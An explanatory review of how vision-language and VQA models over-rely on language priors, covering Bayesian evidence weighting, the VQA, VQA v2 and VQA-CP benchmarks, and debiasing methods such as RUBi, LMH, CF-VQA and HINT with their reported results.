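# Whether training against prior-driven answers teaches models to defer to evidence

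## What does it mean to answer from a prior instead of the evidence?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input. People use these models to read documents and medical scans, and engineers build them into robots and cars. Much of this work amounts to visual question answering (VQA), which means answering a question about an image in words. Since about 2015, researchers have documented that VQA systems often give the usual answer to a question and disregard what the image shows. For most of that time they have also trained models against this habit, lately through preference training, in which a developer adjusts the model to favour the better of two responses or two images. Such training might make a model better at weighing evidence, or it might only correct its answers in cases like those in the training data.

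In a common design, the language model receives an image as a series of tokens, the format it also uses for pieces of text. An encoder network first cuts the image into small square patches (*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives 16 by 16 pixels as an example) and computes a list of numbers for each. A second component, the projector, converts those lists into image tokens. These join the tokens of the question in one sequence, and the language model predicts the next token from the whole sequence, as *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, divides an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 image tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The language model has usually learned from a great deal of text before it receives its first image, so it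 can draw an answer from the image tokens and from what it learned earlier about how such questions are usually answered.

A model's prior and the evidence can disagree. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a peacock with three legs. Models often answer "2" when asked how many legs are visible.

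The model's *prior* is what it expects the answer to be before it takes the evidence into account. A researcher can measure it by asking the question without the image. For the peacock question, the prior favours two. This is a *language prior*, since it comes from the wording of the question and the usual facts about peacocks. The answer "2" is a *prior-driven answer* if the model would have given it whatever the image showed. The image is a *counterfactual image*, meaning one made or edited to show something unusual. The image and question together form a *conflict item* because the image supports one answer and the prior another.

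A picture of an ordinary peacock would make a poor test because a model can answer "2" either by counting the legs or by recognising the bird and recalling how many legs birds have. As Wang and colleagues point out, examples on which both methods give the same answer cannot show which one the model used. Whether the prior and the image conflict also depends on the model. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) counted an item as a conflict for a given model only if the model favoured the prior's answer when it received no image. Of 500 unusual pictures from one collection, between 391 and 425 met this criterion, depending on the model.

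Conflict items usually involve a *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is tested on. Nearly all peacocks in an ordinary photo collection have two legs, so a model that has learned to answer "two" for peacocks makes almost no mistakes there but fails on a test full of three-legged ones. Outside the laboratory, the shift may be rare but still matter a great deal. Vankadaru and DuTell give the examples of an abnormal finding in a scan and an unusual obstacle on the road. They add that the answer is fluent either way, so the user cannot tell that the model ignored the image.

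### Why a model should have priors at all

A good model still has priors. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation of the mathematics, gives the example of an HIV screening test in a population where about 1 person in 100,000 carries the virus. A positive result is 500 times as likely for a carrier as for anyone else, but a person who tests positive still has less than a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the virus, because carriers are so rare. A doctor who ignored that prior and relied only on the test would misinform nearly everyone who tested positive.

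Human perception relies on priors too. When people estimate the length of a line or the duration of a sound, their estimates shift towards the average for such things. The Gershman Lab's textbook chapter *The Bayesian brain* cites experiments in which this shift grew when the experimenters shortened the stimulus or added noise to it. This is roughly how a prior should work, because it should count for more when the evidence is poorer.

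The peacock answer is faulty because the model gave its prior too much weight relative to the picture, even though the picture was clear and the question was about it.

### The balance in numbers

Bayes' rule states what the right balance is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives a version of it in odds: to get the odds of a hypothesis after some evidence, multiply the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio says how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

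posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

"Posterior" means after the evidence. Log-odds of zero mean that the two answers are equally probable. One answer is more probable if the log-odds are positive, and the other if they are negative.

Suppose a model must say whether a banana in a photograph is yellow or green, and these are the only possible answers. Its prior, before it takes the photograph into account, is 95% for yellow, or odds of 19 to 1. The photograph is clear and shows a green banana. It would be 50 times as likely to look this way if the banana were green as if it were yellow. In natural logarithms, with positive numbers favouring green, the prior contributes −2.94 and the photograph +3.91. They add up to +0.97, which means odds of about 2.6 to 1 for green, or a probability of 72%. The model should answer "green", but with some uncertainty.

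A second model has the same prior and sees the same photograph, but gives the evidence only half its weight. The photograph contributes +1.96 instead of +3.91, so the sum is −0.99. The model therefore gives green a probability of 27% and answers "yellow", even though the photograph clearly shows a green banana.

Finally, suppose the photograph is so blurred that it favours green by only 3 to 1. At full weight, the evidence contributes +1.10 and the sum is −1.85, which gives green a probability of about 14%. "Yellow" is now the right answer, even though the image by itself points to green.

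A multiplier on the evidence term, call it *w*, covers all these cases:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + *w* × log of the likelihood ratio

A model's *evidence weight*, *w*, is how far a given amount of evidence moves its answer, in log-odds, as a share of what Bayes' rule prescribes. A model that follows Bayes' rule has *w* = 1, and the second model above has *w* = 0.5. The idea comes from the study of human judgement, where the economist David Grether put separate weights on the evidence and the prior in 1980. The Gershman Lab chapter reports that when people judge which of two urns a marble came from, the fitted weight on the prior is close to 1, but the weight on the evidence is systematically below 1, so their answers move in the right direction but not far enough. Researchers have recently fitted similar weights to vision-language models, for example in *Vision-Language Models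 Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026).

Log-odds are convenient here because the strength of a piece of evidence does not depend on the prior. As Arbital explains, evidence that is twice as likely under one answer as under the other shifts the log-odds by the same amount for a confident observer as for an undecided one. A researcher can therefore ask the question with and without the image and measure the shift separately from the prior.

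Accuracy alone is a much less precise test. If the half-weight model sees an equally clear photograph of a green object whose usual colour it favours by only 3 to 1, it gives green a probability of about 70%. It answers correctly, and only a stronger prior would expose its fault. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model underweights evidence, either. A model that gives evidence full weight but has an exaggerated prior of about 134 to 1 for yellow would also put green at 27% for the green banana. So would a model that balances prior and evidence correctly but whose encoder reduces the photograph's evidence from 50 to 1 to 7 to 1. Each of these three faults needs a different remedy.

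### What counts as weighing evidence

A training method that makes models say "green" for green bananas has not necessarily taught them to weigh anything. At least two cruder rules would produce the same answer. One is to follow the image always, however poor it is. The other is to avoid the usual answer always. The banana tells them apart once there are three photographs instead of one:

| Rule | Clear photograph, looks green | Blurred photograph, looks green | Clear photograph, looks yellow |
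|---|---|---|---|
| Full evidence weight | green | yellow | yellow |
| Half evidence weight | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| Always follow the image | green | green | yellow |
| Always avoid the usual answer | green | green | green |

In the first column, the ordinary conflict item, three of the four rules give the same answer. A benchmark made only of clear conflict items would therefore score those three nearly the same, and a model that always avoided the usual answer would get full marks without looking at the picture. That rule gives the wrong answer in the third column, where the image and the prior agree. Only the second column distinguishes a model that weighs evidence from one that follows images blindly.

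A simple example shows how much accuracy a model can lose by following images blindly. If 95% of bananas are yellow and a blurred photograph shows the right colour 75% of the time, whichever colour that is (a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 with errors falling equally on both sides), a model that always follows the photograph is right 75% of the time. A model that always says "yellow" is right 95% of the time, and full evidence weight leads to the same answers. With clear photographs, at a ratio of 50 to 1, following the image and full evidence weight are both right about 98% of the time, while the prior alone is still right 95% of the time. If half the bananas are green instead, the prior alone drops to 50%, but a model that follows clear photographs stays at 98%. This distribution shift explains why a rule can look harmless in training and fail later.

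A model can also give an image too much weight by using it to answer a question that is not about the image. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object *usually* is. A recoloured picture has no bearing on that question, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should add nothing to the log-odds. Yet the models gave the usual colour in only 17.7% to 55.7% of cases, compared with more than 90% when the pictures had their ordinary colours. Training these models to rely more on the image would probably make this fault worse.

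A *disposition to weigh evidence* is a tendency to let clear evidence override a prior and to rely on the prior when the evidence is weak. This tendency must be stable across tasks and kinds of evidence. *w* need not equal exactly 1, a standard that people miss even in experiments with marbles and urns, but the answer must follow the strength of the evidence.

### Three things the training might achieve

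Suppose a developer trains a model on pairs of responses about pictures of recoloured fruit, where the better response names the colour in the picture and the worse one names the fruit's usual colour. Afterwards, the model makes fewer mistakes. It helps to separate three claims about what has happened, because each stronger claim needs additional evidence.

The most modest claim is that the model now makes fewer errors on cases like those it was trained on. We can establish this by testing it on new pictures of blue strawberries and green bananas. The improvement is useful if users ask about such cases, but a model could achieve it by learning that questions about the colour of fruit tend to have odd answers.

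A stronger claim is that the model now uses images more in general. Testing this requires conflicts between image and prior that the training left out, such as those involving peacocks' legs after training on the colours of fruit. The model's answers should change when the relevant part of the picture changes, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures should hold up. A model that follows every image, even a blurred one, could also meet all these conditions.

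The strongest claim is that the model has become better at weighing evidence of any kind, which is the disposition defined above. If so, its answers should return to the prior as a picture deteriorates, and a picture should not affect them when the question is about something else. The improvement should also extend to evidence that is not visual, such as a document that contradicts what the model learned in training. Evidence weight can be measured for text too. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave language models written scientific evidence piece by piece and recorded how far their log-odds moved. After sixteen pieces, the model that moved furthest towards the truth had multiplied its odds by about 2.7, and the one that moved least by about 1.4. If training on pictures improved weighing in general, it should improve results of this kind as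 well. Larger movement alone would not be an improvement, because a model that moved further on every document, sound or unsound, would have become more credulous.

Training against prior-driven answers could give models corrections that hold only near the training data, a general habit of consulting the image, or a disposition to weigh evidence. Each is a stronger claim than the one before, and a good benchmark score can mislead readers about which has been shown. A developer who reports fewer prior-driven answers on a test of conflict items has shown the first, perhaps part of the second, and nothing yet about the third. The question is which of these claims the experiments support.

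## How did researchers find that visual question answering models ignored the image?

The first VQA dataset appeared in 2014, according to *Visual Question Answering* (Kafle and Kanan, 2016). The early datasets were small, and the best known had fewer than 3,000 images. A much larger one followed a year later, and researchers built most of the later tests from it. For *VQA* (2015), Agrawal, Lu and colleagues took 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO collection and paid online workers to write three questions about each. They asked for questions that would stump a "smart robot" and that nobody could answer without the image. Ten other workers then answered each question, usually in a single word.

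A model's answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten workers gave exactly that answer, two-thirds if two did, and one-third if only one did. A model can therefore get marks for an answer that most of the workers didn't give, which raises all the scores below a little.

In the team's best model, one network turned the question into a list of numbers and another did the same for the photograph. A third network combined the two lists and picked one of the 1,000 most common answers in the training data. As a control, the team trained a version that received only the question.

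| Who answered, and from what | Score |
|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.7% |
| Commonest training answer for the question's opening words | 37.5% |
| Network, question only | 50.4% |
| Network, question and photograph | 57.8% |
| People, question only | 40.8% |
| People, question and photograph | 83.3% |

Adding the photograph raised the network's score by about seven points and people's by more than 42. The question-only network beat people who had not seen the photograph, probably because it had learned which answers were common in this dataset, while the people had only general knowledge.

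Still, the network did use the image for some kinds of questions. In a simpler version of the network, adding the photograph raised the score on "what sport" questions from 38% to 81%, and on "what animal" questions from 23% to 60%. On "how many" questions the score fell from 44% to 40%, and on questions beginning "is the" it hardly changed. The image helped when the general look of the scene was enough to answer the question, but the network did about as well without it when the answer depended on a detail.

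Many answers could be guessed from the question alone, partly because the world is predictable and most bananas are yellow. The way people ask questions also gave answers away. The workers were looking at the photograph while they wrote, so they asked about a clock tower when there was one. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, calculated that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would score 87%. Habits can also favour "no", because people mention leaves when a tree has none. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, found 22 questions beginning "are there leaves on" in a set of clipart scenes, and answering "no" to all of them scored 98%.

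### The same answer for different pictures

A high question-only score shows that a model can score well without the image, but not that a model given the image answers without using it. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) examined three models that received the image, including the winner of that year's VQA Challenge, the field's annual competition.

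The researchers first cut the questions short. Given only the first half of the words, the models gave the same answer as they did to the full question for between 40% and 49% of questions. The researchers then took the 263 questions that occurred with at least 25 different photographs and counted how often each model repeated an answer. On 56% of these questions, the simplest model gave the same answer for at least half the photographs. For the other two models, which used attention to give some regions of a picture more weight than others, the figures were 42% and 40%.

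A model that repeats one answer for different photographs can still be right. Workers asked "What covers the ground?" only when snow covered it, so a model that always answered "snow" was always right. On the questions where the Challenge winner repeated one answer for just over half the photographs, it was 73% accurate, compared with 60% overall. Agrawal and colleagues therefore called the behaviour in some sense "correct", given what the models were trained on. A model trained to reproduce a dataset's answers gains little from examining the picture if the usual answer is nearly always right. Repeating the usual answer causes errors when that answer is wrong for the picture. The simplest model, for example, failed on a photograph of green safety cones when the most similar training examples all showed orange ones.

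### Two pictures for every question

The first remedy was to change the data so that the question alone no longer predicted the answer. This requires pairing each question with at least two pictures that have different answers. Balancing "yes" and "no" over the whole dataset would not have been enough, because a network could still learn which answer was more common for each kind of question. Goyal and colleagues point out that the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, while for "Is the man standing" it was "no" 69% of the time.

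Zhang and colleagues used yes/no questions about clipart scenes, which are easy to edit. Workers made the smallest change to each scene that would flip the answer. If the question was whether a cloud covered the sun, they could move the sun into open sky.

On the original test, a question-only model scored 78.9% and the team's own model, which also received the scene, scored 79.2%, too close to show which model had access to the scene. On the balanced test, their scores fell to 66.0% and 68.1%. When the team trained both models on balanced data instead, the model that received the scene rose to 74.7%, while the question-only model scored 63.3%, about the same as always answering "no".

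The team also ran a stricter test, in which a model got credit only if it answered correctly for both scenes of a pair. A model that sees only the question must score zero because it gives both scenes the same answer. The team's own model got 9.8% of pairs right after training on the original data and 34.7% after training on balanced data. A coin tossed separately for each scene would get 25%. The score after balanced training is not far above that, and the score after the original training is so far below it that the model must usually have given both scenes the same answer.

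Photographs are harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues looked for existing ones to pair with the originals. They showed a worker 24 photographs similar to the original and asked for one where the question still applied but the answer was different. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, and the original dataset became known as VQA v1. The team tested a question-only network and three models that use the image: the 2015 network described above, one called HieCoAtt, and MCB, the 2016 Challenge winner.

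| Model | Trained and tested on original data | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Trained and tested on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| 2015 network | 54.4% | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1% | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

All four models lost between six and seven points when only the test changed. The loss could have come from the weaker priors or from the new photographs, which are hard to tell apart from the old ones. The question-only network never sees the photographs and lost as much as the others, so most of the loss probably came from the weaker priors. The recovery in the last column is partly due to more training data, because the balanced training set was about twice as large. With a balanced set of the original size, MCB reached 56.1%.

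Performance again looked worse on the pairs than in the averages. When trained on the original data, HieCoAtt gave the same answer for both photographs in 59.9% of pairs. Training on balanced data reduced this to 49.4% and raised the share of pairs with two correct answers from 13.5% to 17.7%.

Balancing weakened the priors but did not remove them. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable partner among the 24 photographs, for instance when they needed a banana that was not yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common of the ten new answers was still the old one. Pairing also does not make all answers equally common, and "baseball" and "tennis" were still the most common answers to "what sport". Even with perfect pairs, a model given only the question could be right about one photograph in each pair and earn half the marks.

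Pairing also could not solve the problem that the training and test questions came from the same pool. Any skew in answer frequencies that remained in the training set also remained in the test set, so a model that memorised it in training still scored higher on the test.

### Different priors in training and test

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed that advantage without collecting any new data. They divided the existing questions differently and called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". There are two versions, one made from VQA v1 and one from VQA v2. The procedure was as follows:

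1. Pool the training and validation questions of the dataset.
2. Sort them into groups by their opening words and their correct answer. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" joins "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white". The same question about a black dog belongs to another group.
3. Assign whole groups to the test set or the training set. After each group that goes to the test set, find the unassigned group that covers most of the words the training set still lacks, and put it in the training set.
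4. Stop when the test set holds about a third of the data, and put everything left over in the training set.

No combination of question type and correct answer then appears in both the training and test sets. In the version made from VQA v1, the most common answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. In the version made from VQA v2, it is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test. The third step ensures that the test does not simply require unknown words, and about 95% of the test answers are among the 1,000 most common answers in training. Both sets use the same kind of photographs, so unfamiliar images cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

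The team trained and tested six models on the ordinary split of the data, then again on the new one. The models included neural module networks, which build a separate network for each question based on its grammar, and SAN, a widely used attention model.

| Method | VQA v1 → VQA-CP v1 | Drop (points) | VQA v2 → VQA-CP v2 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer per question type | 35.1% → 8.4% | 26.7 | 32.1% → 8.8% | 23.3 |
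| Question-only network | 48.2% → 20.2% | 28.1 | 43.0% → 16.0% | 27.1 |
| 2015 network | 54.4% → 23.5% | 30.9 | 51.6% → 19.7% | 31.9 |
| Neural module networks | 54.8% → 29.6% | 25.2 | 51.6% → 27.5% | 24.2 |
| SAN | 55.9% → 26.9% | 29.0 | 52.0% → 25.0% | 27.1 |
| MCB | 61.0% → 34.4% | 26.6 | 59.7% → 36.3% | 23.4 |

The first method should score zero on VQA-CP, since its answers are wrong by construction. It scores about 8% because it gets partial credit on questions where the workers disagreed. Every model with access to the image lost at least 23 points, several times the loss on balanced pairs.

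The losses were largest on questions with few possible answers. On VQA-CP v2, MCB's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 41.0% on yes/no questions, but only from 51.8% to 40.6% on questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number. Random guessing would get about half of the yes/no questions right, so MCB must have favored the wrong answer. A model that learned the usual answers in training would do this, because the usual answers are different in the test. In VQA-CP v1, for example, the usual answer to "is there a" questions is "no" in training and "yes" in the test, and all the models fell by about 70% on them.

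### A model that separates seeing from guessing

Agrawal and colleagues thought that ordinary models confuse two uses of a question. A model can use "What color is the plate?" to determine where to look in the image and to determine that the answer will be a color. A single network that learns both uses at once can learn to associate plates with white. Their model, GVQA ("grounded" VQA), modifies SAN to handle the two uses in separate components.

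The visual component receives the photograph and the question without its opening words, so it gets "plate" but not "What color is the". It finds the relevant region and predicts which of about 2,000 concepts appear there. For a photograph of a dog, the result might be "black", "dog" and "furry". A second component receives the whole question but not the photograph, and picks one of 50 clusters of similar answers, such as colours. A final component combines the two results and returns "black", the only one of those concepts that is a colour.

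Yes/no questions are handled differently. A simple grammatical rule extracts the concept to look for, such as "green" from "Is the cone green?", and another network checks whether the visual component found it. This check does not use the question's opening words, which would have indicated whether "yes" or "no" was the more common answer.

GVQA scored 39.2% on VQA-CP v1, against 26.9% for SAN, and 31.3% against 25.0% on VQA-CP v2. It kept its lead when the team repeated the division with four different random seeds. But nearly all of the gain on v1 came from yes/no questions, where GVQA scored 64.7% and SAN 35.3%. On questions about colours, sports and the like, GVQA scored 24.9% and SAN 24.7%. When the team replaced the grammatical rule with an ordinary trained network, GVQA's overall score dropped to 27.3%, close to SAN's. The gain thus came mostly from turning yes/no questions into a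 check of the picture, and separating the two jobs did little for the questions that had motivated the design.

GVQA also scored lower than SAN on the ordinary split of VQA v1, with 51.1% against 55.9%, and on VQA v2, with 48.2% against 52.0%. This would be expected, because GVQA can make less use of priors and the priors are right in these tests. The team suggested that a future model might fall back on general knowledge, for example that the sky is usually blue, when it was unsure of what it had recognised. Such a model would begin to weigh the evidence, but GVQA has no mechanism for this. Adding one could hardly have raised its score on VQA-CP, where the usual training answer to a type of question is almost never correct.

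### What a drop on VQA-CP can explain

VQA-CP is good evidence on one question, which is how far a model's score depends on the answer frequencies in its training set. It remained useful after the models of 2016 were obsolete. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) tested versions of two later models, ViLBERT and ALBEF, most of them pretrained on millions of captioned images. They still scored 22 to 26 points lower on VQA-CP than on VQA v2. The best version scored 72.1% on VQA v2 and 49.6% on VQA-CP. Better networks and more data had raised scores on both tests but left most of the gap between them.

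A high score is harder to interpret than a drop, because a model can also get one by avoiding answers that were common in training. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, guessed answers at random, favouring those that had been rare in training, and scored 83% on the yes/no questions of VQA-CP v2 without using any images. Many developers had by then tuned their methods to this split of the data. The test also varies only the link between a question's opening words and its answer, so it cannot reveal a prior that comes from the picture itself, such as predicting a racket whenever the picture shows a tennis court.

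The drop also doesn't explain why a model gave a particular wrong answer. A model that answers "tennis" for a photograph of a skier may give too little weight to the evidence, have an exaggerated prior, or have an encoder that loses the evidence. Any of these three faults could also make a model call a green banana yellow.

Some errors have nothing to do with priors. Agrawal and colleagues trained models on one dataset, tested them on another, and examined the failures by hand. Some errors looked prior-driven, as when a model answered "helmet" to a question about the protective gear of a skateboarder who wore none. Others came from unfamiliar wording. A model that had learned about dogs from questions beginning "What animal" did badly when asked "Who is holding the Frisbee?" Still other answers were correct but got no credit, such as "white and blue" for a plane that human annotators had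 labeled "white". When people judged the answers, rather than a program that compared words, accuracy rose by up to 33.5 points, though models still did worse on unfamiliar datasets than on the ones they were trained on.

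## Did the early debiasing methods make models use the image?

From 2018 to 2022, researchers developed many ways to keep a VQA model from learning the skew in its training data. They called this "debiasing" and measured success mainly on VQA-CP, the test in which the usual answer to each type of question differs from the usual answer in training. Most of the methods modified the same network, UpDn (for "bottom-up and top-down attention"). An object detector picks out regions of the photograph, typically 36, and UpDn weights each region according to the question. With ordinary training, UpDn scores 63.5% on VQA v2 and 39.7% on VQA-CP v2.

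Ordinary training reduces a *loss*, a number that is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability and large when it doesn't. The *gradient* of the loss shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce it, and an example with a larger gradient changes the model more. If nearly every banana in the training data is yellow, a model can reduce its loss a lot by learning to answer "yellow" whenever a question mentions bananas. The debiasing methods changed the loss or the examples so that learning this would no longer reduce the loss as much.

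### Making the question a poor guide to the answer

If the list of numbers that encodes the question is enough to predict the answer, a VQA network can do well without the image. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, attached a second, smaller network that receives only this list and learns to guess the answer from it. They then trained the main network to make the guesser fail:

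main network's loss = L(answer) − λ × L(guess)

L(answer) is the ordinary loss, L(guess) is the guesser's loss, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The guesser is an *adversary* because its training reduces L(guess) while the main network's training increases it.

If λ is too large, the list loses information that the network needs, such as that "What color" calls for a colour. The team therefore added a term that rewards the main network for being more certain with the image than the guesser is without it. They argued that a model may reasonably expect the sky to be blue, but that seeing the image should change how sure it is. This is close to weighing evidence, but the term rewards certainty whatever the image is like, so it also favours a confident answer about a blurred photograph.

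The method raised the accuracy of SAN, an older attention model, from 25.0% to 33.3% on VQA-CP v2, but raised UpDn's only from 39.7% to 41.2%. UpDn's accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.3% to 65.5%, while its accuracy on "other" questions, whose answer is not yes, no or a number, fell from 46.1% to 35.5%. The adversary removed information about the answer from SAN's encoding of the question. A fresh question-only network trained on that encoding scored 24.8% on the training data without the method and 13.9% with it. UpDn's results show that removing such information doesn't ensure that a model will use the image instead.

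### A question-only branch during training

Another family of methods combines the main network's answers with those of a question-only network during training. If the question-only network already supplies the usual answer, the main network gains little by learning it too. At test time, the developer uses only the main network.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe a simple version called the bias product. It multiplies the probabilities that the two networks give to each answer and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

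combined probability ∝ main network's probability × branch's probability

Suppose 95 of 100 bananas in the training data are yellow and five are green. The branch gives yellow a probability of 95%. At the start of its training, the main network gives each colour 50%. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the combined probability of the correct colour. The size of its gradient with respect to the main network's log-odds equals the combined probability of the wrong colour.

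| Training example | Loss without branch | Gradient without branch | Loss with branch | Gradient with branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana (easy) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Green banana (hard) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

Without the branch, the 95 yellow bananas push the main network towards "yellow" with a total strength of 47.5, while the five green ones push it towards "green" with a total of only 2.5. With the branch, both totals are 4.75, so they cancel out. The main network can then reduce its loss only by using something in the photographs that distinguishes green bananas from yellow ones.

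RUBi, which Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019) introduced in *RUBi*, works in a similar way. Its branch produces a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and this number multiplies the main network's score for that answer:

combined score = main network's score × σ(branch's score)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the team's example, the branch lowers the loss on a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06 and raises the loss on a green one from 0.69 to 1.20. On VQA-CP v2, RUBi raised the score of the team's own network from 38.5% to 47.1% and UpDn's from 39.7% to 44.2%. But the networks' attention hardly changed. Its correlation with maps of where people looked went from 0.431 to 0.443 for the team's network and from 0.449 to 0.446 for UpDn, compared with 0.623 for humans.

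The bias product, which is meant to remove a prior, can instead produce the opposite prior, much like the rule of always avoiding the usual answer. Clark and colleagues showed this in a task without images, where a model had to choose one of three labels for how two sentences were related. They added a token that usually indicated the correct label, and a flag that marked the cases where the token was random. In the flagged cases, the main network learned to subtract what the branch would add. Without the branch, it then gave the label indicated by the token an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

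Their remedy was to let the network choose how much the branch should count in each case:

combined log-probability = log(main) + g × log(branch) + a constant

Here *g* is a non-negative number that the network computes from each example. In the sentence task, *g* was about 1.9 when the token was informative and about 0 when it was random, and the average probability for the token's label returned to 34.5%. The network can also set *g* to zero everywhere and learn the prior itself, so the full method, LMH, adds a penalty when the branch's contribution is too even across answers. On VQA-CP v2, UpDn scored about 52% with LMH.

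These formulas closely resemble Bayes' rule in log-odds. The branch supplies the prior, and the main network learns the term for the evidence. Clark and colleagues derive the bias product from Bayes' rule, assuming that the biased feature and the rest of the input are independent once the correct answer is known. But removing the branch at test time also removes the prior, along with *g*, the only part of LMH that learned when to rely on a prior. Even if the training worked perfectly, the remaining network would follow the image however poor it was, and would call the blurred banana from the earlier example green.

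### Subtracting the question's effect

Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, objected that discarding the branch also discards useful knowledge, such as the fact that "what color" calls for a colour. Their method, CF-VQA, keeps the branch at test time and subtracts its effect. It has three components, which score each answer from the question alone (z_q), from the image alone (z_v) and from both together (z_k). One version of the method then computes:

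final score = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k) − log σ(z_q + 2c)

In the second term, a learned constant *c* replaces both scores that depend on the image, so this term estimates what the model would have answered from the question alone. The model gives the answer with the largest final score.

This formula does more than remove the prior. Suppose an image supports yellow and green equally, so that z_v and z_k add up to 2 for both, and the question branch gives yellow 3 and green 0. With *c* set to zero for simplicity, yellow's final score is log σ(5) − log σ(3), or 0.04, and green's is log σ(2) − log σ(0), or 0.57, so the model answers "green". When the image supports two answers equally, the formula favours the rarer one, whereas Bayes' rule favours the more common one. Training may partly offset this by changing the three scores, but there is little reason for it to do so on VQA-CP, where the usual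 training answer is almost always wrong.

### Changing the examples or the attention

Other methods change the training data. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2020) describes CSS, which makes new examples by masking parts of existing ones. CSS measures how much each object in the image contributes to the model's score for the correct answer, then masks the most important objects and trains the model on what is left, with a changed label. If the model answers "green" when shown only the objects that were masked, "green" no longer counts as correct for the image without them. CSS can also mask important words in the question instead.

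The idea is appealing because a model that still answers "green" after the banana is removed is clearly not relying on the banana. But CSS alone improved accuracy only slightly. *Visual Perturbation-aware Collaborative Learning for Overcoming the Language Prior Problem* (Han, Nie and Yin, 2022) reports 41.2% on VQA-CP v2 for CSS, against 39.8% for plain UpDn. The 59% that other papers report for CSS comes from combining it with LMH.

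*Taking a HINT* (2019) presents HINT, a method that uses records of which parts of an image people looked at to answer a question. HINT computes how sensitive the probability of the correct answer is to a small change in each region's features. It then penalises the model if ranking the regions by sensitivity gives a different order from ranking them by human attention. SCR, a related method by Jialin Wu and Raymond Mooney, only separates important regions from unimportant ones. It penalises the model when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does, or when an important region influences a wrong answer more than the correct one.

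Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) collected the published results in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering via Distinguishing Superficially Similar Instances*. Every row uses UpDn except RUBi's, whose baseline scored 38.5% on VQA-CP v2 and 63.1% on VQA v2.

| Method | VQA-CP v2, all questions | VQA-CP v2, yes/no | VQA-CP v2, other | VQA v2, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.7% | 42.3% | 46.1% | 63.5% |
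| Adversary | 41.2% | 65.5% | 35.5% | 62.8% |
| RUBi | 47.1% | 68.7% | 43.2% | 61.2% |
| HINT | 46.7% | 67.3% | 45.9% | 63.4% |
| LMH | 52.5% | 69.8% | 45.5% | 61.6% |
| CF-VQA | 53.6% | 91.2% | 45.0% | 63.5% |
| CSS with LMH | 59.0% | 84.4% | 48.2% | 59.9% |

Nearly all of the steady improvement in overall scores came from questions with few likely answers. Most of it was on yes/no questions, where random guessing would get about half right. On questions whose answer is a number, LMH scored 44.5% and CSS with LMH scored 49.4%, up from 11.9% with ordinary training. On the "other" questions, which are much harder to guess, only CSS with LMH beat ordinary training, by about two points. CF-VQA scored 91.2% on the yes/no questions of VQA-CP but 82.5% on those of VQA v2, where the usual answers are the same in training and test. This is odd, because changing the usual answers between training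 and test shouldn't make the questions easier for a model that answers from the image.

### Random cues worked as well as correct ones

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether HINT and SCR owed their gains to better attention. They retrained models with both methods, using the wrong cues. In one version, they inverted the human scores, so that the model learned to rely on the regions people had ignored. In another, they gave each region a random importance score, and in a third, they drew new random scores on every pass through the data. They averaged the results over five runs.

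| Cues used in training | HINT, VQA-CP v2 | SCR, VQA-CP v2 | HINT, VQA v2 | SCR, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain UpDn) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Random, new each pass | 48.1% | 49.2% | 59.4% | 61.5% |

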